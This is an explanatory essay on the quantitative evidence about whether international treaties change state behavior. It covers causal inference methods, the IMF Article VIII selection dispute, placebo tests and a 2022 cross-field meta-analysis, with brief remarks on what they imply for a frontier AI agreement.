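# Do international treaties change state behavior? The quantitative evidence and what it implies for an AI agreement

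## What a treaty effect is and how it is measured

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Some are called conventions, protocols or charters, but according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the title normally makes no legal difference. States have concluded treaties on tariffs, torture, whaling, chemical weapons and cigarettes, usually in the hope that governments would behave differently than they would have otherwise. Whether governments do so is an empirical question, and the answer also matters for treaties that do not exist yet, including a possible agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), because the record of older treaties is most of the available evidence.

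Political scientists came to the question late. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2011), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, cite Stephen Krasner's count of articles with "international law" in the title in the three leading international relations journals. He found three from 1973 to 1979, none in the 1980s and two from 1990 to mid-1999. Titles are a crude measure, since some work on treaties used other terms in its titles. Much of that work consisted of case studies with the encouraging message that states mostly keep their treaties, with little enforcement.

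*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepted that states had a good record of keeping treaties, but argued that this proves little because most treaties ask for only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. From the late 1990s on, researchers increasingly used data on many states over many years to look for changes in behavior. *The Future of Human Rights Scholarship* (Loeffler and Versteeg, 2018) reviewed fifteen years of such studies in human rights alone, and *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies across all fields.

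### The life of a treaty

Governments first negotiate a text and adopt it, either by the consent of all participants or, at an international conference, usually by a two-thirds vote. Then they sign it. For most important treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty. It shows that the state is willing to continue the process, and it requires the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

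A state consents to be legally bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. A state that did not sign in time can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. States may also enter reservations when they join, declaring that certain provisions will not apply to them, so two parties to the same treaty may have different duties.

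A ratified treaty may not yet be in force. It enters into force when its own conditions are met, typically when a fixed number of states have consented, and some treaties also require particular kinds of state to be among them. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which codifies these rules, was signed on 23 May 1969 but did not enter into force until 27 January 1980, according to its entry in LegaCarta's treaty database. A state can later leave a treaty by withdrawal or denunciation, which the World Coalition's *Glossary of the Second Optional Protocol* defines as an act expressing the will to end its obligations under the treaty.

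Researchers borrow the word "treatment" from medicine for the thing whose effect they want to know, and they have to decide when it starts. The right date depends on how the treaty could work:

- Signature is the natural start if a public promise already moves governments, or if they begin to adjust in expectation of what follows.
- Ratification fits if the force comes from the legal bond and from new domestic law.
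- Entry into force fits if each state acts only because others have the same duty, as when one country cuts tariffs in return for another's cuts.
- Withdrawal ends the treatment, and a researcher can then look at whether the old behavior comes back.

The date from which a study measures change can decide its result. If a government rewrites its laws two years before it ratifies so that it can comply from the first day, a study that measures change from ratification will count the reformed behavior as "before" and find hardly any change. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, describes something close to this at the International Monetary Fund, where governments choose when to accept the obligations of Article VIII of its charter and often wait until they are ready to comply. The rule still gives them a goal to work towards, but a before-and-after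 comparison around the date of acceptance would miss that influence.

### Compliance, treaty effect and problem solved

Compliance is behavior that matches the treaty's rules, whatever the reason for it. The treaty effect is the difference between what a state did under a treaty and what it would have done without it. Raustiala calls this difference "effectiveness" when it is in the desired direction. Whether the underlying problem improved is a separate question.

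The collapse of the Soviet economy shows that states can comply with a treaty and pollute less without the treaty having any effect. Factories in the successor states closed or cut production, so their pollution and waste fell, and these states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties. The treaties caused none of this reduction, so the treaty effect was zero. Raustiala expected the violations to return once the economies recovered.

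Whaling shows how compliance can come about by design. For most of their history the international whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect and almost nothing changed. (Even the compliance was partly fiction: Raustiala adds in a footnote that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data.)

A demanding rule that people often break can change behavior more than an easy one that everyone follows. Raustiala's best example comes from domestic law, the Clean Air Act. In the late 1980s, Los Angeles could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days a year. By 1999 the estimate was under sixty. The city was still violating the standard, but its air was much cleaner. Raustiala credits the Act with part of the improvement, while conceding that other factors may have helped.

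For this reason the share of states in compliance cannot be used to measure the treaty effect. Downs and colleagues offer a related measure, the "depth" of a treaty, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty has no effect if governments ignore it, because depth measures what the treaty requires rather than how states respond. Effects can also be harmful. Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out that some institutions make matters worse, for instance by provoking a backlash.

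### The comparison nobody can observe

Take one state in one year, and let Y be some behavior that researchers can measure, such as its average tariff or its sulfur emissions. Then

treaty effect = Y(with treaty) − Y(without treaty).

Both terms refer to the same state in the same year. The state was either under the treaty or not, so only one of the two values ever occurs. The other is the counterfactual, which cannot be observed, even with better record-keeping. Every treaty effect reported in this literature therefore includes an estimate of the counterfactual.

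The measured effect of a treaty depends heavily on how one estimates what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues mention two rough methods: assuming that the situation at signing would have lasted, or projecting the earlier trend forward. Suppose a country has an average tariff of 30 percent, which has been falling by one percentage point a year. It signs a trade agreement, and five years later the tariff is 20 percent. If the tariff would otherwise have stayed at 30 percent, the treaty effect is a cut of ten points. If the earlier trend would have continued, the tariff would have reached 25 percent anyway, and the treaty effect is a cut of five points, half as large.

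Sometimes an event allows a better comparison, which researchers call a natural experiment. In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, and in the first months the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent. Raustiala, who takes the figures from a study by Robert King and Cass Sunstein, reads them as a sign that the old limit had restrained a small group of drivers, though most people had never strictly obeyed it. But most of the very fast drivers came from other states, and the lack of a limit may have attracted some of them. If so, part of the rise reflects a change in who was on the road. Treaties seldom allow a comparison even this good.

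### Borrowing the counterfactual from other states

Instead, researchers usually compare states that joined with states that did not. The simplest version of this comparison, difference-in-differences, needs four numbers. The invented numbers below represent average emissions of a pollutant, in thousands of tonnes a year, before and after a treaty.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
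| States that joined | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| States that stayed out | 90 | 85 | −5 |

Comparing the joiners with their own past gives a cut of 20. That overstates the treaty's effect, since emissions also fell among the outsiders, perhaps because fuel became more expensive everywhere. Comparing the two groups afterwards gives a gap of only 5, which understates the effect because the joiners started out dirtier. Difference-in-differences subtracts the outsiders' change from the joiners' change, which gives −20 − (−5) = −15. The method assumes that without the treaty the joiners' emissions would have fallen by 5, as the outsiders' did, from 100 to 95. They fell to 80, and the method attributes the remaining 15 to the treaty.

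The estimate depends on that assumption, which no one can check directly. It fails if the states that joined were already going to cut emissions faster than the others, a problem called selection. It also fails if the treaty changes what non-members do. The treaty looks more effective than it is when factories move from member states to non-members, because the move raises non-members' emissions, and less effective when non-members copy the new standard.

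Actual studies work with panel data, that is, observations of many states, or pairs of states, over many years. The standard equation extends the table to all of them at once:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + d × T(i,t) + e(i,t)

Here Y(i,t) is the behavior of state i in year t, and T(i,t) equals 1 if the treaty applied to that state in that year and 0 otherwise. The fixed effects are a(i) and b(t). The constant a(i) differs by state and captures whatever does not change about that state over the period, such as its geography or colonial past. The constant b(t) differs by year and captures whatever affects all states alike, such as a world recession. The error term e(i,t) is the variation that neither the fixed effects nor the treaty accounts for, and d is the estimate of the treaty effect. Fitting the equation to the four numbers in the table gives d = −15.

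Leaving out the year terms can make a treaty appear to have an effect when it has none. According to Loeffler and Versteeg, Adam Chilton and Eric Posner made this criticism of earlier research on human rights treaties. Respect for human rights has improved over time, and nearly every state has now ratified most of the treaties, so ratification and better conduct are correlated whether or not one causes the other. When Chilton and Posner accounted for both facts, the positive correlations disappeared. Near-universal membership also leaves few non-members to use as a comparison when estimating how members would have behaved without the treaty.

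Fixed effects remove what is constant about a state and what is common to all states in a year, but not a change within one state at one time. For example, a new government may ratify the convention against torture and close secret prisons in the same month, though it might have closed them without the convention. The estimated treaty effect would still include the whole improvement. Researchers deal with this problem in several ways, including placebo tests, in which they run the same analysis where the treaty could have no effect.

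Some people also distrust quantitative studies of treaties altogether. Loeffler and Versteeg describe historians as perhaps the most skeptical, since for them a causal claim requires deep knowledge of the context, and a panel study reduces an entire country to a set of variables. The complaint has some force, because T can equal 1 both for a country whose parliament wrote the treaty into its criminal code and for a country whose government forgot it.

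### How sure an estimate is

Suppose a study reports the cut of 15 from the example above. Chance events also affected emissions in those years, so the estimate could easily have been higher or lower. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays because of chance. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives the 95 percent confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. If the interval excludes zero, researchers call the result statistically significant at the 5 percent level, which means that an estimate at least this far from zero would occur less than one time in twenty if the true effect were zero.

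With a standard error of 10, the interval around −15 runs from about −35 to +5. It includes zero, so the study would report no significant effect. Yet the data are also compatible with a cut of more than a third, and the best single guess is still 15. Now take a second study that estimates a cut of 1 with a standard error of 1. Its interval runs from −3 to +1, and it too reports no significant effect. This one does tell us something: if the treaty reduced emissions at all, it probably did not reduce them by much. The two studies would look alike in a list of findings that recorded only whether each was significant. (Significance does not mean importance either. An estimate of −3 with a standard error of 1 is significant, and the cut is small.)

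Poirier and Hoffman titled their paper *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. How well a set of statistically insignificant results supports that claim depends on how many of them have narrow confidence intervals.

Treaty studies tend to produce wide confidence intervals. A panel of 150 states over 40 years has 6,000 rows, but a country's laws and habits change little from year to year, so the rows provide far less evidence than 6,000 independent observations would. Careful researchers enlarge their standard errors to account for this. Those who don't will report too many significant effects.

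*Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, an analysis of child mortality and vaccination rates, summarizes an earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons. She found that ratifying the convention had a weakly significant benefit for measles vaccination and no significant effect for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. These results alone do not show that the convention's effect differed between the vaccines. One estimate can be statistically significant and another not, even when their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so a researcher would have to test the difference itself before claiming one.

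## Why states that join differ from states that do not

Suppose a hundred states each emit 100 units of a pollutant. Fifty of them have already decided to cut emissions by 20 percent, because their old coal plants are due to close. A treaty that requires a 20 percent cut opens for signature, and these fifty join, since it requires only what they already plan to do. The other fifty plan no cut and stay out. Five years later, each member emits 80 units and each non-member 100. Every member has complied, and comparing the two groups suggests that the treaty cut emissions by 20 units per member. The true effect is zero, because every state did what it had planned to do anyway.

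Difference-in-differences gives the same wrong answer because both groups started at 100. Fixed effects do not help either, because the states differed only in what they were about to do. Studying a thousand states instead of a hundred would shrink the standard error and make researchers more confident in the wrong estimate. Even knowing every government's secret plans would not be enough, because all the states that planned a cut joined. A fair comparison needs some states that planned the same cut but stayed out.

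In general,

observed difference = treaty effect on members + (what members would have done without the treaty − what non-members did).

The term in brackets is the selection bias. In the example, −20 = 0 + (−20 − 0).

Selection can also hide the benefit of a treaty that works. Suppose another hundred states each hold 100 political prisoners. Fifty of the governments face unrest and plan to raise the number to 120. They expect trouble from aid donors, so they ratify a human rights convention for the diplomatic credit. The convention gives local lawyers just enough leverage to hold the number at 110. The other fifty governments don't need the credit, so they stay out and keep 100 prisoners each. Imprisonment has risen by 10 among the members and not at all among the rest, so the convention appears to have made repression worse, although it kept each member's number 10 lower than it would have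 been. The observed difference is the convention's effect plus the difference that would have arisen without it: 10 = −10 + (20 − 0). *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) makes the same point with a medical comparison. If people choose whether to take a new drug, the sick will take it and the healthy won't, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the drug from that of the disease.

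The direction of the bias depends on why states join. When a treaty's rules constrain its members and joining brings few other benefits, states already willing to comply join first. For example, a government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up little by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the worst offenders may have the most to gain from joining if it earns them praise and breaking the rules has few consequences.

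Selection is also part of why Downs and colleagues gave little weight to high compliance rates. When governments write treaties and decide which to join, they consider what they expect to do anyway.

### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Political scientists have debated this problem using Article VIII of the charter of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises, among other things, to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current transactions. New members may keep their existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement that has no time limit, and many have done so for decades. Acceptance is voluntary and irrevocable. The IMF offers no direct reward for it and hardly ever punishes a breach.

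Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that acceptance nevertheless restrains governments through their reputation with investors and traders. A government that has promised open payments and then blocks them looks unreliable, and investors and traders can take their business elsewhere. Her data covered 3,100 country-years from 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. In the raw data, governments restricted payments in 76 percent of the country-years without the commitment and in 26 percent of those with it.

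Some of that gap has nothing to do with law, since countries with weak growth or volatile terms of trade restrict payments more often. Simmons controlled for such conditions in a logit model, a regression for outcomes that either happen or do not. For a country that had restricted payments a year earlier, she estimated an 87 percent chance of restrictions without the commitment and 69 percent with it, a difference of 18 percentage points. The difference peaked at about 27 points two years after the last restriction. After five years it was about 2 points, because by then hardly anyone went back to restrictions, bound or not. (Acceptance was no guarantee. The Dominican Republic was bound for all 31 years of the study and had restrictions in every one of them.)

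Simmons found that acceptance was not random. Richer countries and those more dependent on trade accepted sooner. She explains in a footnote that she did not correct for this because she saw no obvious way to do so with her data, and because an anonymous reviewer thought her control variables probably took care of the problem.

Von Stein used the same data to examine the years before countries accepted Article VIII. About four years before acceptance, the share of these countries with restrictions began to fall, from 70 percent to 31 percent. During those four years, their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries already bound. The Fund's procedure helps explain this, because its staff usually urged a country to remove its restrictions before urging it to accept Article VIII. Even long before acceptance, countries that eventually accepted also restricted less than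 countries that never accepted.

To deal with causes that nobody had measured, von Stein built a selection model, which estimates the decision to join and the later behavior together. In simplified form:

a state joins if wγ + μ > 0

a state restricts payments if xβ + αT + ε > 0

Here w and x stand for measured conditions such as growth, γ and β for their weights, and α for the treaty's effect. T equals 1 for states that have joined. The unmeasured factors that push a state towards joining are in μ, and those that push it towards restricting are in ε. A finance minister's private conviction that currency controls are bad policy would raise μ and lower ε. An ordinary regression does not account for this link, so its estimate of α includes the effect of the minister's conviction. It overstates how much the treaty restrains states when μ and ε are negatively correlated, as here, and understates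 it when they are positively correlated, as for the governments that planned more arrests.

Her full model has separate restriction equations for members and non-members. The estimated correlation was −0.53 among members, which was highly significant, and −0.34 among non-members, which could have been chance. With the correction, commitment made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens governments. Qualifying takes enough effort to keep out those that do not mean to comply, so investors can learn about a government from its acceptance, even though accepting does not change what the government does.

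Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may join because it intends to comply, then be tempted to break its promise a few years later in a crisis it did not foresee, and the promise could affect what it does then. They also argued that the treaty may have caused the early reforms, since a government might remove restrictions before acceptance because it will soon be held to a promise. Von Stein had considered this reading. She objected that countries behaved best in the year of acceptance and then partly relapsed, which is not what she would expect from governments trying to build a reputation. She also objected that concern about a future promise could hardly explain differences that existed many years earlier.

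The reply's statistical criticism was more damaging. Von Stein had added a variable to her joining equation that equals 1 only in years after a country has joined. That variable predicts membership perfectly, so a model of this type has no valid solution, though some software will print one. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of joining above 0.999999. Simmons and Hopkins also changed her assumptions one at a time. Setting both correlations to zero, which turns off the correction for selection, raised the estimated first-year effect from 9.8 points to 13.7. Selection therefore accounted for about 4 points, far less than she had claimed.

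Most of the gap between the two papers came from how they controlled for the time since a country's last restriction. Simmons had used smooth curves, and von Stein had used two indicator variables. With von Stein's time controls and no correction for selection, Simmons's model gave an effect of about 12 points for countries one year past their last restriction. This clears her of the charge of selection bias, but it also shows that the size of her original effect depended on a technical choice with no clearly right answer.

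Simmons and Hopkins then used matching, which compares each state that joined with one that stayed out but had looked the same beforehand. They divided the data into six-year periods. In 66 of these, a country accepted Article VIII in the fifth year, and another 1,634 could serve as comparisons. For each period they calculated a propensity score, the estimated probability that a country with those characteristics would accept. The score averaged 0.43 for the countries that accepted and 0.02 for the possible comparisons, so most of the comparisons were too different to use. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 to a period with a similar score and the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. To capture political will, which von Stein had treated as unmeasured, they added openness to capital flows, membership in the world trade regime and democracy. They estimated that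 acceptance reduced restrictions by 24.2 points in the following year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

That interval contains both von Stein's 13 and Simmons's 27, so the matched estimate is consistent with either. The joiners in the matched data were also unusual. In one of the matched datasets, 66 percent of them still had restrictions in the year before they accepted, about twice the share that von Stein reports for future members in general. Since the Fund generally refused to let a country accept while restrictions remained, many of these countries must have dropped them as a condition of entry, which the matched non-members did not face. Part of the 24 points may therefore come from this entry condition, which is closer to screening than to the effect of having made a promise.

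Still, neither side's estimate for the first year after restrictions end is zero. The evidence supports a modest restraint, perhaps 10 to 25 points, when governments are most likely to reimpose restrictions. The evidence that the legal promise causes this restraint is much weaker.

### Treaties that should have no effect

Article VIII is only one rule, but *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks 2016) tested more broadly how often the usual methods find treaty effects where there should be none. Chaudoin and colleagues collected sixteen published studies, almost all from three leading political science journals, on subjects with little or no connection to trade, including torture, literacy, life expectancy and whether a country had a legislature. They reran all 94 regressions in those studies, adding only a variable for membership in the World Trade Organization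 (WTO) or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

In this placebo test, about 10 percent of the 94 results should be significant by chance at the 10 percent level, but 34 percent were, many by a wide margin. Taken at face value, the results would mean that joining the trade regime lengthens life by about 2 percent and makes a state 6 percent more likely to have a legislature.

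Trade may really make people healthier, or trade rules may work in ways nobody has thought of, so they repeated the exercise with the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which requires licenses for trade in certain animals and plants. CITES membership was significant in 27 percent of the regressions, and in one of them it was associated with an 8.1 percent fall in infant mortality.

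They then removed any corrections the original studies had used and applied each common correction in turn. The table gives the share of regressions with a significant placebo effect. If the corrections worked, every figure would be near 10 percent.

| Correction | GATT/WTO | CITES |
|---|---|---|
| As originally published | 34% | 27% |
| None | 44% | 35% |
| Country fixed effects | 29% | 36% |
| Year fixed effects | 36% | 42% |
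| Country and year fixed effects | 20% | 25% |
| A separate time trend for each country | 17% | 26% |
| Country trends and country fixed effects | 20% | 31% |
| Matching | 31% | 22% |

Combining country and year fixed effects, the standard method in the treaty literature, still produces at least twice as many false effects as it should. Adding a correction does not always help. Country fixed effects removed fourteen of the false WTO results but created eight new ones. This happens because several unmeasured causes can bias a result in opposite directions and partly cancel out, so removing one of them may increase the total bias.

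Chaudoin and colleagues attribute the false results to selection, but some may have another source. They calculated statistical significance in the same way as the original studies, some of which may not have allowed enough for how slowly treaty membership and outcomes change. Chilton and Posner (2018) raise this concern about research on human rights treaties in *Treaties and Human Rights*. Researchers can test for the problem by using invented ratifications of those treaties as a placebo. The 94 regressions also come from only sixteen studies, so they are not independent, and nine of those studies produced no false WTO effect. A false effect here means any significant result, helpful or harmful, so the exercise does not show that the literature is biased toward finding that treaties help. It does show that a significant coefficient from a standard panel study is weak evidence on its own.

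### What the remedies assume

Every method of correcting for selection relies on an assumption about how the states that joined a treaty would have behaved if they had not joined, which nobody can observe. Some of these assumptions are much more believable than others.

Matching assumes that once two states are alike on everything measured, which one joins is a matter of chance. Simmons and Hopkins accept that this is a strong assumption, but they defend matching partly because it produces a list of paired countries, which people who know the cases can check for differences the data missed. Chaudoin and colleagues are less hopeful because, in their simulations, matching made the two groups almost identical on every measured characteristic but still produced estimates of effects that did not exist.

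Selection models allow for unmeasured causes, but they have to assume how those causes are distributed. Von Stein's model assumes that its error terms, μ and ε, follow a joint normal distribution, which no one can check. To be reliable, the model also needs at least one variable that affects whether a state joins but does not otherwise affect its behavior. Simmons and Hopkins objected that she gave no reason to think her variables met this condition.

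Economists use the term "instrument" for a variable that affects whether a state ratifies a treaty but doesn't affect compliance in any other way. With a good instrument, researchers can estimate the treaty's effect without fully modeling why states join. For example, if a flood closed some parliaments in the week of their ratification votes and had no other lasting consequence, researchers could use the delay as an instrument and compare the states it held up with those it didn't. Real instruments are hard to find because the officials who decide whether to ratify are largely the same people who decide whether to comply, as Chaudoin and colleagues point out. Almost anything that influences the first decision will therefore influence the second.

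In 2013 the political scientist Yonatan Lupu proposed using a spatial model to estimate what governments want. Such a model places states on a scale based on many recorded choices, such as votes at the United Nations or decisions about other treaties, much as analysts place legislators from left to right by their votes. Researchers can then compare a treaty's members with non-members at similar points on the scale, which accounts for differences that income and regime type miss. The method assumes, though, that a government's general outlook also reflects its plans on the treaty's subject. A state might vote with the liberal democracies on nearly everything and still have its own reasons to keep a particular weapon.

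Synthetic control is useful when only one or a few states join. Suppose a country joins a treaty in 2010, and a mixture of 60 percent of one non-member's emissions and 40 percent of another's matches the country's emissions in every year from 1990 to 2009. After 2010, the same mixture estimates what the country would have emitted outside the treaty, and the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions is the treaty's estimated effect. As a placebo test, researchers can repeat the procedure for each non-member to see how often a gap that large appears by chance. A long and close match before 2010 makes it less likely that a stable hidden difference explains the gap afterwards. But the method fails if the country joined because its plans had just changed. It would fail for the fifty polluters with coal plants due to close, because their emissions were the same as everyone else's until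 the closures began.

Researchers can also leave the bias uncorrected and estimate how large it would have to be to explain away the whole effect. Chaudoin and colleagues recommend calculating how strong selection on unmeasured causes would have to be, relative to selection on measured ones. They tried this ratio on the finding that WTO membership raises government revenue as a share of the economy, which is almost certainly false because the WTO limits tariffs, a source of revenue. When they used all the control variables, the ratio was 1.41, which makes the finding look sound. When they used only the five variables that theory connects to WTO membership, it fell to 0.72, so fairly ordinary hidden differences could account for the entire effect. The test's reliability therefore depends on how well the researcher understands why states join.

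### Experiments on opinion

Random assignment would remove selection. Researchers cannot randomly assign treaties to states, but they can randomly assign information about treaties to people. Geoffrey Wallace asked American adults about interrogation methods that include torture and told a random half of them that these methods would violate international law and treaties the United States had joined. That half was 6 percent less supportive of the methods than the other half.

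Adam Chilton ran a survey on solitary confinement in American prisons. One group read that critics say the practice violates prisoners' human rights, another read that critics say it violates human rights treaties the United States has signed, and a third read neither. The general appeal to human rights made no difference, but mentioning the treaties made people about 4 percent more likely to favor reform. In Pakistan, Chilton and two colleagues surveyed about 600 people on four women's rights reforms that a United Nations treaty committee had recommended. Support was higher among those who were told that the committee had recommended them.

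These results are free of selection bias because respondents were randomly assigned what to read. They support one step in a possible explanation, that a treaty gives a government's critics a better argument. But the experiments varied a sentence in a questionnaire, not the country's legal obligations. A shift of 4 or 6 percent in stated opinion may fade within a week, and even if it lasts, it has to change votes, court rulings or lobbying before a prison changes its rules. Most of the experiments also took place in the United States, a stable democracy, whereas the observational studies that find benefits from human rights treaties find them mainly in countries moving towards democracy.

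## What the reviews across all fields found

Researchers usually study one treaty or one field at a time, so comparing the effects of trade treaties with those of environmental ones means comparing studies with different data and methods. Steven Hoffman, a lawyer and health researcher at York University in Toronto, has led two attempts to compare the fields directly. Both grew out of public health, where experts had been calling for new treaties on alcohol, obesity and antibiotic resistance, often modeled on the tobacco convention. There was little evidence on whether such treaties would achieve anything.

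Because few existing treaties deal with health, Hoffman and Røttingen (2015), in *Assessing the expected impact of global health treaties*, collected 90 quantitative evaluations of treaties on trade, finance, human rights, conflict and the environment. They concluded that treaties consistently succeed in shaping economic matters but consistently fail to achieve social progress. They also saw a difference between the fields in whether people with the power to act on a treaty had an incentive to do so.

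The word "consistently" was probably too strong. A year later, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) published *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for a larger review, and described the results of the same 90 evaluations as mixed. They also conceded that the earlier review had not searched the literature systematically. That review had summarized the evaluations in words, without combining their estimates.

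The larger review appeared in 2022. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes ten years of work in which his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. In a meta-analysis, Hoffman and colleagues statistically combined 199 estimates from 82 of these evaluations, covering 53 treaties. They call these 82 the higher-quality studies, but co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do international treaties work?*, that only about 82 had reported their results in enough detail. The averages exclude nearly two thirds of the 224 evaluations.

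The table gives the verdict for each field and the number of treaties it is based on. The treaty numbers come from *More harm than good*, a Down To Earth news report on the review.

| Field | Treaties | Significant effect in the intended direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security | 28 in total | No, in any of the four |

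The North American Free Trade Agreement was one of the successes. According to ABC 17 News, the researchers found that it had increased foreign direct investment and trade between industries. Among the design features they compared, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with larger effects in treaties outside trade and finance. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful estimates.

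In the plan, Hoffman and colleagues predicted that treaties on the economy and national security would have larger effects than treaties on social well-being or the environment. They were right about the economy, but found no measurable effect for security. They based the prediction on the 90 earlier evaluations, which they also sent straight to the last stage of screening for the new review. The two reviews therefore probably share many studies, so their agreement about trade is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

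It is also unclear whether trade and finance treaties succeeded because of their subject or because they removed restrictions. The plan predicted larger effects for treaties that deregulate than for treaties that regulate, and for treaties aimed at foreign policy rather than domestic policy. A typical trade agreement fits both descriptions because it lowers tariffs, which are restrictions on foreigners. With only 20 economic treaties, most of them probably alike in these respects, it would be hard to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of deregulating. This matters for frontier AI because an agreement to limit its development would have to regulate.

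### How a meta-analysis combines studies

Counting the studies that found a significant effect is the simplest way to summarize a literature, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose two independent studies of a treaty each estimate an effect of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10. Neither estimate is significant, so the count is zero out of two. Combined, the two studies give an estimate of 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.07. This estimate is significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.29.

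A meta-analysis gives precise studies more weight. In the basic version, each estimate counts in proportion to

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

so a study with a standard error of 0.05 counts four times as much as one with 0.10. This version assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. That may be reasonable for twenty trials of one drug, but nobody expects a fisheries agreement and a ban on landmines to have the same effect. The team therefore planned a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effects themselves vary. Its weights are

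weight = 1 / ((standard error)² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects. If τ is 0.2, the more precise of the two studies counts only about 1.2 times as much as the other, because even a perfect study of one treaty reveals little about the rest.

The result is an average across a mixed group of treaties, which can hide the ones that work. In an invented example, three of five environmental treaties have no effect, two have an effect of 0.4, and researchers know all five effects exactly. The average is 0.16. If the five stand for a larger population of treaties, the standard error of that average is about 0.10, and the confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.36. A reviewer would report no significant effect for the field, although two of the five treaties work well.

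Hoffman and colleagues wrote that they would be liberal in deciding what to pool, that they expected the effects to vary a great deal, and that they would use meta-regression to look for the reasons. In a meta-regression, each row is an estimate from a study, and the explanatory variables are features of the treaty or the study, such as the year of the treaty or the type of data. This method can show that treaties with some feature tend to have larger estimated effects, but not that adding the feature to another treaty would enlarge that treaty's effect, because negotiators do not choose features at random.

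Pooling also doesn't remove the selection bias in the original studies. If every study overstates a treaty's effect by 0.1, their average will too, even if its standard error is small. The team rated only 2 of the 82 studies as having a serious risk of bias. It had planned to use ROBINS-I, a standard tool for rating studies without random assignment. Reviewers who use it in other fields rate about half of their studies as having a serious risk of bias or worse, mostly because something other than the treatment could explain the result. The team had already set weaker studies aside, which may explain some of this gap. Even so, its ratings look generous for a literature in which Chaudoin and colleagues found false effects in at least a fifth of their regressions with the usual controls.

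Poirier and Hoffman report a surprising result for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It had two of the largest estimated beneficial effects on social outcomes and civil liberties, reducing child labor and making migration to new member countries easier. Trade could have both effects. But GATT membership also produced many of the false effects in the placebo test, so these estimates may also be false and need more support than a regression coefficient.

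### Putting tariffs and torture on one scale

Before averaging the estimates, the team had to express tons of pollution, dollars of trade and scores for political repression in one unit. In the plan, Hoffman and colleagues chose the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = difference in average outcome between the groups / standard deviation of the outcome

The standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies. If treaty members emit 15 thousand tons less than non-members and the standard deviation is 50 thousand tons, the SMD is 0.3. If members score 0.3 points better on a human rights index with a standard deviation of 1, the SMD is also 0.3. By the rule of thumb in the plan, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

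The effect size depends on which standard deviation goes into the formula. The plan mentions two, the variation within the groups of states being compared and the variation before and after the treaty. If emissions vary by 50 thousand tons between states but a typical state's own emissions vary by only 5 thousand tons from year to year, the same cut of 15 thousand tons is an effect of either 0.3, which is fairly small, or 3, which is enormous. Unless every study uses the same kind of standard deviation, the averages combine effects measured on different scales.

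The choice of outcome also matters. For the tobacco convention, which the plan uses as an example, possible outcomes range from advertising bans and tobacco taxes to lung cancer rates and life expectancy. A government can ban advertising within a year, but lung cancer takes decades to develop. The plan treats all outcomes as equally important, so a treaty's score depends partly on how far removed the measured outcomes are from what the treaty requires. This may favor trade treaties, since cutting tariffs affects imports quite directly.

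Published descriptions of the scale the team finally used differ. The 2022 paper describes standardized effect sizes, which fits the plan. Poirier and Hoffman write in their summary for policymakers that the team converted study outcomes to Z-statistics, but they label the accompanying chart "standardized effect sizes". A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, so it measures how strong the evidence is, not how large the effect is.

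Suppose two studies each find an SMD of 0.1, with half of their independent observations under a treaty and half not. The first has 400 observations, so its standard error is about 0.1 and Z = 0.1/0.1 = 1. The second has 6,400 observations, so its standard error is about 0.025 and Z = 0.1/0.025 = 4. The treaties have the same estimated effect, but the second looks four times as effective on the Z scale because its study had sixteen times as much data.

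Trade researchers usually have more data. A study of human rights in 150 states over 40 years has 6,000 rows, while a study of trade between every pair of those states over the same period has 447,000. If the rows were independent, the same SMD would give a Z-statistic nearly nine times as large in the trade study. The rows are far from independent, so the trade study's real advantage is smaller, but it could still account for part of the gap between fields. Pooling Z-statistics would also give every study about the same weight, because a Z-statistic has a standard error of about 1 whatever the size of the study.

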